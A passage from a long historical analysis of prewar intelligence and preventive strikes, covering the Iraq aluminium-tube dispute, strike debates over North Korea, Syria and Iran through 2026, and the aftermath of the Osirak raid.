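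The Department of Energy, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, replied a day later that the tubes more likely had another use. Within a month, its analysts had found that the tubes could be used in a small artillery rocket called the Nasser 81.

| Tube | Length | Outside diameter | Wall thickness | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tubes Iraq tried to buy in 2001 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
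| Nasser 81 rocket tubes that Iraq declared in 1996 | 900 mm | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Zippe centrifuge rotor (closest version) | 332 mm | 76 mm | 1 mm | Another aluminium alloy |
| Beams centrifuge rotor | About 900 mm | 76 mm | 3.2 mm | Duralumin |

The CIA's case relied on the two old centrifuge designs in the table. Its analysts thought Iraq would build aluminium rotors because they were the only kind it had built without much foreign help. They also argued that Iraq was demanding more precision than any rocket needed, paying as much as $17.50 a tube and using middlemen to hide its orders. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, supported the CIA and said the tubes would make poor rocket bodies.

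The Energy Department's specialists agreed that the tubes could be turned into rotors, but thought it very unlikely that Iraq intended to do this. The walls were three times too thick for Zippe's design, and Beams's design had never worked beyond a pilot plant. Before the 1991 war, German engineers had helped Iraq build a carbon-fibre centrifuge with four to five times the output of one using the aluminium tubes. With those tubes, Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 machines to make one bomb a year, and there was no sign that it was buying the bearings and end caps for them. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube, so the $17.50 price was not suspicious. The specialists also pointed out that bicycle seat posts could be just as precise as the tubes.

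President Bush later appointed a commission under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman to investigate the intelligence failure. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* shows that analysts could have found out before the war whether the tubes were for rockets. The army centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications for the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, army analysts called this "a poorly disguised cover story". By then almost any evidence would have seemed to support the CIA's theory.

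The CIA's later tests had the same flaw. Its contractors spun the tubes 31 times, and only one sample reached the necessary 90,000 revolutions per minute without visible deformation. It held that speed for 65 minutes, while a working rotor has to spin for years. The agency's centrifuge analyst later explained why it had not involved the Energy Department: "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove."

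#### The estimate and the dissents

The administration was already arguing for war when Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate in September 2002. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, though one Energy Department analyst said the process normally took four to six months. In interviews for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, several analysts complained about the haste, but many said more time would not have changed their main conclusions. The committee agreed that the deadline had not caused the basic errors.

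Most agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and called its pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence". The Energy Department thought the tubes were probably not part of that programme, a view the main judgments noted in parentheses. In a separate box, the State Department's intelligence bureau found no "compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive programme, would not estimate when Iraq might have a bomb, and thought the tubes were far more likely meant for artillery rockets.

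The Energy Department weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq had restarted its programme, as it had in *Iraq* (2002), its technical note on the tubes. It cited Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission found this reasoning flawed. The department's representative at the drafting meetings denied any political pressure, but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had not restarted its programme. The department's agreement left the State Department's bureau alone in rejecting the main conclusion.

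#### What the public heard

On 8 September, three weeks before the estimate was ready, National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". She added, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." Her staff had heard about the Energy Department's doubts almost a year earlier, according to the *New York Times* investigation *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, as reproduced by PeaceLink.

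In October the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons that left out the dissents on the tubes, the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found. Where agencies disagreed, the public read only that "most analysts" held a view. Bush received a one-page summary that did mention the objections of the Energy and State departments, according to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006). Secretary of State Colin Powell was more open than Rice. He told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that the purpose of the tubes was disputed, but said most American experts believed they were for centrifuges.

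On 16 March 2003, four days before the invasion, Cheney said of Saddam on television, "We believe he has, in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons", according to AlterNet's *We told you so* (2005). No intelligence agency believed this, and Cheney later said he had misspoken.

### The inspectors return

UN inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002, after the Security Council threatened serious consequences if Saddam kept them out. The IAEA made investigating the tubes one of its main tasks. At the Nasser factory, its inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets made from older tubes of the same kind. Many spare tubes had corroded outdoors, which explained why Iraq wanted a protective coating on the new ones. The inspectors also matched changes in Iraq's tube orders to internal records of attempts to make the rockets more accurate.

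On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. He also reported that documents about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger were forgeries. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date fell on a Friday. The CIA had not examined the documents closely, though the State Department had raised serious doubts about them in October 2002. Within days the CIA accepted that the documents were not authentic, but it still insisted that the tubes were for centrifuges.

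Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, had found no stockpiles. Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Blix said he needed months, rather than weeks or years, to finish the remaining disarmament tasks. The invasion began on 20 March.

By then the threat of war had achieved much of what Scowcroft wanted. The advocates could reply that Saddam had let the inspectors in only because a large army was gathering on his border, and that the United States could not keep it there indefinitely. That was a serious argument for a deadline, but while the army waited, the inspectors were disproving the main evidence for a nuclear programme.

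### What the inquiries found

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had stopped enriching uranium in 1991 and that its ability to start again had decayed. It found only one offer since then to sell Iraq uranium, which Iraqi diplomats had turned down. It linked the tubes to rockets, though a few details remained unexplained, including why Iraq had accepted less precise tubes from its own factories. It also found signs that Saddam hoped to resume the programme once sanctions ended. Pollack had therefore been largely right about Saddam's ambitions but wrong about how well containment was working.

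The WMD Commission reported in 2005 that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was almost entirely wrong. It blamed poor information and careless analysis, and reported that analysts universally denied having changed their judgments under political pressure. But the commission had no authority to investigate how officials had used the intelligence, as SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* notes, so its report cannot clear those officials of misusing it.

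The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the officials' statements in a report it adopted by ten votes to five in 2008. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, the committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008), acknowledged that intelligence, though flawed, had supported many of the statements. But he said that officials had repeatedly left out dissents and caveats, and had implied without evidence that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners. He also said they had ignored warnings that an invasion would destabilise Iraq and give al-Qaida an opening.

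Britain's Chilcot inquiry, which reported in 2016, concluded that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003 and that containment could have been adapted and continued for some time. It also found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that Tony Blair's government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with a certainty the intelligence did not justify.

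### Error, selection or a decision already made

The most charitable explanation for the war is that officials and analysts made an honest mistake. Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had forbidden weapons, as did many opponents of the invasion. After the 1991 war, American analysts discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a bomb than they had thought, and they were determined not to underestimate it again. The CIA made its first judgment about the tubes in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks and any public campaign for war, so pressure from that campaign cannot have produced it.

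Officials clearly selected the intelligence that helped their case. Honest error doesn't explain why the agency refused to check an Italian rocket, or why the public version of the estimate left out the doubts in the classified one. Wolfowitz's department also set up a group to look for links between Saddam and al-Qaida, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found that the department's policy office had improperly circulated its own intelligence analysis. Cheney probably did believe that Iraq was building a bomb, and people can select evidence for claims they sincerely believe. But he and his colleagues kept the public from judging how strong the evidence was.

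It is harder to tell whether Bush had already decided on war. Prados (2008) points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the CIA had drafted most of its public paper by July 2002, two months before Congress asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. Every later change made the charges stronger. Cheney visited the CIA about a dozen times, and Prados thinks analysts censored themselves to avoid trouble. The Energy Department's reluctance to contradict the main conclusion before a war is some evidence of such self-censorship. In July 2002 the head of British intelligence returned from Washington and reported that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy", according to leaked minutes.

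The historian Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), argues that Bush had not yet chosen war in 2002. He says Bush feared another attack, was overconfident about American power, and hoped that the threat of invasion would make Saddam disarm or leave. If so, the policy was a conditional threat until early 2003. Leffler relies heavily on interviews with Bush's officials, who have an interest in this version. But it fits Bush's decision to take the time to go to the United Nations, even though Cheney had warned that doing so would achieve little.

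Even if Leffler is right, Saddam had no weapons to give up in response to the threat. He could only have let the inspectors show that he had none, and American officials tended to treat a lack of weapons as proof of concealment. In *The Achilles Trap* (2024), the journalist Steve Coll uses recordings of Saddam's meetings to show that Saddam misunderstood the Americans too. He assumed that the CIA was good enough to know he had disarmed, so he thought the accusations were a pretext and saw little point in answering them fully.

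The evidence best supports the view that Bush had decided by the summer of 2002 that Saddam must disarm or lose power, and that he did not need an intelligence estimate to reach that decision. The White House never asked for one. When a senator remarked in September that the president did not have an estimate on Iraq, CIA director George Tenet replied that he saw Bush six mornings a week. The mistake about the tubes gave officials evidence for a policy they had already adopted, so they had little reason to look for a correction.

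### Who changed their minds

In January 2004 Pollack wrote in *The Atlantic* that the case for war had been considerably weaker than he had believed. He blamed faulty intelligence and accused the administration of exaggerating it. As a former analyst, he had relied on his old colleagues' estimates, and like them he had assumed that Saddam was hiding something.

Richard Perle, who had chaired a Pentagon advisory board, told *Vanity Fair* in 2006 that if he had foreseen the outcome, he would probably have looked for another way to deal with Saddam. Kenneth Adelman, a board member who had predicted that liberating Iraq would be a "cakewalk", told the magazine that he had overestimated the competence of Bush's team. Both men regretted the results of the invasion but mainly blamed the people who carried it out.

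Colin Powell, who had been the most hesitant of them, said in 2005 that his UN speech was a lasting "blot" on his record. Wolfowitz criticised how the United States had run the occupation but still defended removing Saddam. Cheney still said years later that the invasion had been right.

Pollack went furthest in applying the lesson to another country. When Washington debated bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2013, he opposed military action and argued that the United States could contain a nuclear Iran if it had to. Al Arabiya's *Containing Iran is to do the unthinkable* (2013) still called him an "unreconstructed hawk".

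## North Korea, Syria and Iran: decisions from 2006 to 2026

Three years after the invasion of Iraq, William Perry and Ashton Carter urged the Bush administration to threaten a preventive strike on North Korea. Both were Democrats who had served in President Clinton's defence department, Perry as secretary and Carter as an assistant secretary. They thought Bush had overemphasised preemption and had applied it to Iraq, a much smaller danger than North Korea.

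### A missile on its launch pad

In June 2006 North Korean technicians had reportedly almost finished fuelling a Taepodong, a missile that some experts thought could reach the United States. In *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, Carter and Perry (2006) urged Bush to announce that he would destroy it unless North Korea drained the fuel and returned the missile to its warehouse. They argued that one cruise missile launched from a submarine would be enough, because a fuelled rocket is itself explosive.

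They did not want to rely on missile defence. By the time an interceptor reached the Taepodong, North Korean engineers would have much of the flight data and could use it to build more missiles, then hide them in tunnels. A failed interception would also weaken whatever deterrent value the defences had.

Carter and Perry expected North Korea to threaten all-out war but not to start one, since Kim Jong Il's regime would not survive it. They wanted extra American forces in the region in case they were wrong. They knew South Korea would "vigorously oppose" the ultimatum, so they proposed using no South Korean territory and telling the North that the South had no part in the attack.

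Kim could have complied with this conditional threat far more easily than Stalin could have complied with Russell's. The strike was very likely to hit its target, a single missile standing in the open, but Carter and Perry themselves estimated that North Korea had enough plutonium for six to eight bombs. They did not estimate how long a delay the strike would cause.

Vice-President Dick Cheney rejected the idea the same day. He told CNN that anyone who attacks another nation had "better be prepared to not just fire one shot". *Cheney Rebuffs Call For Pre-Emptive Strike On North Korean Missile Site* (Mannion, 2006) reports that National Security Adviser Stephen Hadley said Bush wanted North Korea to keep its moratorium on long-range tests and return to the six-country talks it had been boycotting since November. Cheney's objection addressed the weakest part of the proposal, its forecast that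 Kim would show restraint. Its proponents had negotiated with North Korea, but they were still guessing, and Seoul lay within range of Kim's artillery. If they were wrong, most of the dead would be citizens of South Korea, an ally that had opposed the strike.

North Korea launched the missile on 4 July, and it failed. Four days later, in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*, Carter and Perry advised striking any further Taepodong before launch. They argued that engineers learned even from a failed test, and that the next strike would be riskier. They described their June article as a call to strike, omitting its condition, and said they had expected North Korea to ignore American warnings. Russell's proposal had the same problem once he stopped expecting the Soviets to comply.

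### Syria: a reactor without a weapons programme

Within a year Cheney was himself arguing for a strike in Syria. In the summer of 2006, Israeli military intelligence noticed an isolated building near the Euphrates, and its director, Amos Yadlin, suspected it was a reactor. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, thought Syria was incapable of building one. According to *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), Mossad hacked the computer of Syria's atomic energy chief in March 2007, while he was in Vienna, and found that Dagan was wrong. Wertman interviewed Yadlin and Ehud Olmert, the prime minister at the time.

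FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is a transcript of American officials explaining their own evidence in April 2008. The building looked harmless from above because Syria had added thin walls and a false roof. In spring 2007 American intelligence obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some inside the building during construction. Analysts matched the windows and ducts in them to satellite images. The tubes for control rods and fuel had the same pattern as those in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, and no power lines led away from the site.

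The agencies gave Bush four judgments, with different levels of confidence:

| Judgment | Confidence at the time of the Israeli strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher afterwards |
| The plutonium was for weapons | Low |

The "low" rating reflected how little direct evidence the officials had. They said they believed the reactor was for weapons, because they could see no other use for it, but they had found no plant nearby for extracting the plutonium and no sign of work on a bomb. They were careful to distinguish their belief from the evidence for it because of what they called lessons from previous experience.

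Bush wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points*, that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. The low rating therefore mattered, but it was probably not decisive. Defence Secretary Robert Gates and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice feared that Syria would retaliate and start a regional war, and they would have feared this even if the agencies had found a bomb workshop. Gates suggested warning Olmert that an Israeli strike could endanger Israel's whole relationship with Washington. Wertman adds that the CIA doubted Israel's reports about the reactor, but this is hard to reconcile with the briefing, at least after the photographs arrived.

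Cheney wanted a strike partly because he thought it would send a message to North Korea and Iran as well as Syria. That benefit did not depend on how close Syria was to a bomb, so he was less troubled than Bush by the lack of evidence of a weapons programme.

#### Olmert goes ahead

Olmert had asked Bush in April to bomb the reactor. He hoped that Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the United States than against Israel, and that Iran would take notice. Most of his generals thought Israel should do it alone. On 13 July Bush telephoned to say he had chosen diplomacy, and offered to send Rice to Israel for a joint press conference that would put pressure on Syria. Olmert replied, "This leaves me surprised and disappointed, and I cannot accept it." By his account, Bush then said that the United States would not get in his way.

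The officials at the 2008 briefing said that Israel had neither asked for a "green light" nor received one. That may be literally true, but a promise not to interfere served Olmert's purposes nearly as well as permission.

Israel's intelligence chiefs had opposed the Osirak raid, but in 2007 their successors all favoured destroying Syria's reactor. Their deadline, like Begin's, was the reactor's start-up, and nobody knew exactly when that would be. The Israeli atomic energy committee estimated that bombing a running reactor beside the Euphrates could endanger millions of people.

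The main resistance came from Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June. He agreed that the reactor had to be destroyed, but he disliked both plans the army showed him. One was discreet enough to avoid a war but might leave the reactor standing, and the other would destroy it but probably start a war. He asked for new plans. Yadlin and others suspected that Barak was waiting for an inquiry into the 2006 Lebanon war to force Olmert out, so that he could take the credit. The air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, found it hard to believe that Barak, a former prime minister, would do that. At a cabinet meeting on 1 August, Barak ordered a general to stop reading out the army's recommendation to strike quickly. Olmert took the general's notes and read them himself.

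In early September an American journalist asked the Israeli embassy in Washington about a Syrian reactor. On 5 September the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, told ministers the air force had to attack that night, before the story came out. He and Yadlin thought war was unlikely if Israel stayed silent, because President Bashar al-Assad could then pretend nothing important had happened. The ministers approved the attack with one abstention. Eight jets destroyed the reactor that night, and Syria claimed it had driven them off.

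### Iran, 2010 to 2012: the chiefs refuse

Dagan, Ashkenazi and Yuval Diskin, head of the internal security service Shin Bet, had all supported the 2007 strike on Syria. In 2010 they resisted a strike on Iran, while Barak, who had wanted to delay the Syrian strike, was pressing for one. Syria's reactor was a single unfinished building, whereas Iran had several sites, some underground, and an ally in Lebanon, Hezbollah, that could fire rockets at Israeli cities.

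In 2010 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Barak, still defence minister, ordered the armed forces to go to "P-Plus", a state of readiness for war. Ashkenazi objected that a strike would be "a strategic mistake", according to The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*. He also thought the order itself was dangerous, and compared it to an accordion that makes music when you play with it. Dagan told the two men that their decision might be illegal, because only the cabinet could start a war. East Idaho News' *Israel Ordered Iran Strike Preparations in 2010, Says New Report* quotes a later interview in which he said they had "simply tried to steal a decision to go to war".

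Barak gave a different account in recordings that an Israeli channel broadcast in 2015. He said he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in three successive years, according to Dawn's *Israel planned to attack Iran three times in recent years*.

| Year | Why Israel did not attack, according to Barak | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ashkenazi would not certify that the army was capable of it | Ashkenazi and Dagan objected to the attack itself and to the way it was being decided |
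| 2011 | The new chief of staff, Benny Gantz, said the army was capable, but two ministers lost their nerve when they heard the risks | Dagan's successor, Tamir Pardo, says Netanyahu ordered readiness to attack within 15 days |
| 2012 | A joint exercise with American forces, and then an election, got in the way | Gantz was ready to obey an order but thought an attack unnecessary |

Barak's and Ashkenazi's accounts of 2010 could both be right. A chief of staff who thinks an attack is a mistake will ask for a lot before he calls it feasible, and politicians can hardly overrule him on a technical question. David Ivry, who commanded the air force in 1981, had said that an air force chief could veto a raid in this way.

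It is also possible that Netanyahu and Barak never meant to attack. Common Dreams (2018) reported Pardo as saying that a prime minister who gives such an order either means it or is "sending a signal", perhaps to Washington. Pardo took the order seriously enough to check whether it was legal. The Jerusalem Post's *Hard to buy Barak's claim that IDF, ministers tied his hands* favours the view that they were bluffing, arguing that no determined Israeli prime minister has ever failed to get a cabinet's approval. It also repeats a report that Barak told ministers Washington no longer opposed a strike, citing a conversation with Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA. The Americans were reportedly furious and sent a transcript of the conversation to show otherwise. If the report is true, it is evidence against a bluff, because Barak would not have needed to mislead the cabinet if he were only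 pretending to want a war.

Barak had a reason in 2015 to present himself as the bold one, and Dagan and Ashkenazi had reasons to present themselves as the men who prevented a war. The minutes that could settle the matter are still secret. Barak consistently said that he and Netanyahu wanted to strike before Iran protected its sites so well that an attack would achieve little, JTA reported.

After leaving office in January 2011, Dagan made his case in the press, calling an attack on Iran a "stupid thing". Diskin said he and many colleagues did not trust the two leaders' motives. Critics answered that such statements made Israel's threats less credible and so eased the pressure on Iran. Yadlin said that Dagan should have resigned if he felt so strongly, and that he had revealed a secret debate to Tehran. The scholarly article *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint* finds that the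 retired officials had influence, mainly by hardening American opposition to a strike. Barak acknowledged this influence when he complained of a "public scare campaign".

### June 2025: two readings of Iran's intentions

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Netanyahu said that day that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, and had originally planned to strike in April. So he had decided in principle to attack months before Israel had the intelligence he used to justify it.

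Israel claimed that Iran had recently taken new steps towards building a weapon, had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, and could produce one within a year or even a few months. But in March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told the Senate that American intelligence agencies believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that no country without nuclear weapons had ever had so much enriched uranium. During the war CNN reported an American estimate that Iran was up to three years from being able to make a bomb and deliver it.

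These claims conflict less than they seem to. Iran would have needed weeks to enrich the uranium further, some months to build a crude device, and much longer to fit a warhead to a missile. The main disagreement was over whether Khamenei had decided to build a weapon. Israel published no evidence that he had, but it treated the stockpile and some suspicious research as enough reason to strike.

President Donald Trump had held Israel back that spring. *The New York Times* reported in April that Gabbard, Vice-President JD Vance, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had voiced doubts about an Israeli plan that needed American help. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the region, had discussed with the national security adviser how the United States might support the plan. Trump chose to negotiate. When reporters reminded him of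 Gabbard's testimony in June, he said, "I don't care what she said." On 22 June American bombers struck three nuclear sites, including Fordow, which was too deep for Israel's bombs to reach.

By then Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days and controlled much of its airspace. Trump knew far more about the risks of joining than he had in April, but his intelligence agencies had not changed their published judgment of Iran's intentions. The change in expected risk explains his reversal better than any new evidence of a bomb.

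### February 2026: advice on both sides

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a much larger campaign that began with the killing of Khamenei. Days before, Trump asked Gabbard whether a full-scale attack was wise, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). She warned of a hard-line successor and a closed Strait of Hormuz, and told him to expect attacks on American forces and allies across the region.

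Vance argued that sanctions were already hurting Iran badly and that a deal, though risky, would do less damage than a war. He said that if talks failed, Trump would have more legitimacy for a quick and overwhelming attack. Brent Scowcroft had made much the same case for inspections in Iraq in 2002. Netanyahu and several of Trump's aides said that Iran was weaker than it had been for decades and that this was a rare chance to dismantle its nuclear programme.

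Accounts of the military's position differ. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* says that several senior national security officials advised against attacking. Ynet, drawing on the same newspaper report, says only that military leaders warned of casualties, strained weapons stocks and problems with readiness. General Dan Caine made no recommendation, but he and Hegseth repeatedly told Trump that they could manage any complications. Crosscheck's *The Oval Office Warnings Before the Iran War* (2026) therefore disputes the popular account that Trump "ignored" his experts. He heard advisers on both sides and overruled Gabbard and Vance. Officials told the *Journal* that the Pentagon's more "decisive" options had won him over.

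Most of Gabbard's warnings soon came true. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states, attacked shipping until the strait closed, and chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. It is not yet clear whether Mojtaba wants nuclear weapons more than his father did. In June he allowed Iran to sign a memorandum repeating its promise never to build them, but said he took a "different view" of what the memorandum should contain.

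Pakistan had helped arrange a first ceasefire on 8 April, and Trump and Iran's president signed the memorandum on 17 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026), the memorandum committed Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under international inspection, and committed both sides to negotiate a final nuclear deal within 60 days. The two sides left the question of whether Iran could keep enriching uranium for that deal. Within two weeks the United States was bombing again, after drone attacks on two ships that it blamed on Iran.

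Trump had said the war would take no more than six weeks. After almost six months it had killed an estimated 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, and Trump had turned to sanctions and a blockade. On 9 November, just after Trump's party lost heavily in the midterm elections, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that the two countries were holding quiet talks and that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might prevent another major round of fighting.

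### What had changed since 2012

Netanyahu was prime minister in 2012, 2025 and 2026, and if his and Barak's orders were sincere, he wanted to attack Iran each time. His wishes alone therefore cannot explain why Israel attacked when it did.

| | 2010–12 | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's most enriched uranium | 20 per cent, less than one bomb's worth | 60 per cent, more than 400 kg | Much the same stock, out of inspectors' reach |
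| Iran's air defences | Old but intact | Israel had destroyed the best batteries in 2024 | Weaker still |
| Iran's allies | Hezbollah strong, Assad in power | Hezbollah badly weakened, Assad overthrown | The same |
| American president | Obama opposed a strike | Trump held Israel back, then joined in | Trump attacked together with Israel |
| Israel's security chiefs | Mostly opposed | In favour | No known opposition |

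The higher enrichment brought Iran closer to a bomb and strengthened Netanyahu's argument. Iran had kept to low enrichment under a 2015 agreement and went to 60 per cent only after Trump abandoned it in 2018. But the greater danger can't fully explain why Israel attacked, because Iran had been enriching to that level since 2021, and for three years Israel did not attack the programme from the air.

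The losses suffered by Iran's allies fit the timing much better. In 2010 Dagan's main fear was a regional war in which Hezbollah bombarded Israel while Washington stood aside. By the end of 2024 Hezbollah could do far less, and Trump was returning to office. The chiefs of 2025 were different men, but they also faced an easier question than Dagan and Ashkenazi had. The state of Iran's air defences probably mattered less, since they were not very good in 2012 either.

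Barak's argument that Israel's window was closing looks weaker in this light. He thought Israel would lose its chance once Iran had buried its sites, and Iran did bury them. Yet thirteen years later Israel could attack with less harm to itself, and American bombers could hit what it could not reach. Nobody in 2012 could have counted on that, and Iran had used the time to accumulate a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium. Still, the advocates of a strike had assumed that only Iran's position would improve with time. In 2026 Netanyahu again argued for striking at once, this time because Iran was weak and he expected the weakness to be temporary.

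## What happened to the programmes that were struck and those that were spared

### Iraq after Osirak

In September 1990, as American troops gathered in Saudi Arabia to confront Saddam Hussein, Israeli leaders said their 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor had kept him from threatening those troops with nuclear weapons. Israeli scientists and military specialists were convinced that the reactor would otherwise have made enough plutonium for bombs by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. In 2002 Ehud Barak said the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years.

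Reiter disputes Barak's figure and says the programme grew after the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed a weapon to deter Israel and would build it in secret. Jafar persuaded him to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." The KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their buildings, and to build walls that would blow out under bombing but leave the structure standing for quick repair.

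| | Before the raid | After the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 400 | 7,000 |
| Money | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Route to a bomb | Plutonium from a French reactor | Enriched uranium, made in Iraq |
| Foreign oversight | French technicians and IAEA inspectors at the reactor | None at the secret sites |

The raid may not have caused all of this growth. Iraq was at war until 1988 with Iran, a much larger neighbour, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. But the raid does seem to have caused the switch to uranium enrichment. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes American investigators, who concluded after 2003 that the loss of the reactor, and Iraq's failure to replace it, had "compelled" Iraq to enrich uranium in secret by the mid-1980s.

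Iraq worked on two enrichment methods, electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 of them. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. The former weapons inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and, by 1997, enough for three more every year.

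Outsiders saw little of Iraq's nuclear work. After Israel's raid, the State Department's intelligence branch warned that the attack might do more harm than good and predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors, according to The Independent (2021). That forecast was much more accurate than Israel's claim to have removed the danger, but the inspectors who entered Iraq in 1991 were shocked by how far the programme had advanced.

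#### How the programme ended

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a single bomb from the fuel for its research reactors. That fuel included the highly enriched uranium that France had delivered in 1980, which had survived the Israeli raid. The American-led air campaign interrupted the work in January 1991. Its planners began with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty. If those counts are comparable, the initial list covered about a tenth of the sites, even though American satellites had been watching Iraq for months.

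Under the ceasefire, inspectors could go where they liked. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away electromagnetic separation equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Over the next three years they destroyed or removed what they found, and by early 1994 they had taken the last of the highly enriched uranium out of Iraq. Farley, in *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, credits the 1991 war with effectively ending the programme. The inspectors deserve much of that credit, because the bombers did not know about most of the sites when the war began.

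#### Whether the raid gained any time

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who used new Iraqi sources, gives a more mixed verdict than Reiter. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) finds that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. In her account, Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how, which it could have used if it ever acquired a better reactor that nobody inspected.

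Her claim that there was no earlier weapons programme conflicts with the story that Saddam ordered a bomb in December 1979. Reiter took that story from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza. Saddam's son-in-law, after his own defection, called Hamza a "professional liar". Saddam had certainly spoken of an Arab bomb before 1981, but the evidence that he had organised people to build one is much weaker.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best he knows of. Tamsett points out that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 and argues that the switch to uranium created supply and engineering problems that Iraq could not overcome in time. But he assumed that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. Iraqi scientists also had not solved several bomb-design problems by 1991, including the explosive lenses and the neutron initiator, and they would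 have faced the same problems with plutonium.

The disagreement is mainly about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not bombed the reactor. The table uses Albright's estimate to give 1995 as the year Iraq would have had bombs after the raid if it had stayed out of Kuwait. The other dates are rough inferences from estimates made at the time and from Reiter's argument.

| Assumption about Iraq without the raid | First bomb | Effect of the raid |
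|---|---|---|
| Israel's alarming intelligence report of 1980 was right | 1981 or 1982 | About 13 years gained |
| Nobody stopped the plutonium, but the bomb designers were as slow as they really were | After 1991 | Less than 4 years gained |
| Inspectors and France blocked the plutonium, and Iraq turned to secret enrichment later than it did | After 1995 | Time lost |

The first row is the least plausible, because Iraq would have had to solve in one year the design problems it had not solved in ten. Choosing between the other two means guessing how firm France would have been. The raid may therefore have gained Israel a few years or lost it a few. Either way, the raid led to a bigger and better hidden programme. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody in Begin's cabinet could have predicted, led to that programme's end.

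### Syria

Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in September 2007. It cleared the ruins within weeks and later put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited the site once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles had come from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the reactor's fuel was still unaccounted for, and the agency disclosed that samples from another site, thought to be connected with the reactor, also contained processed uranium.

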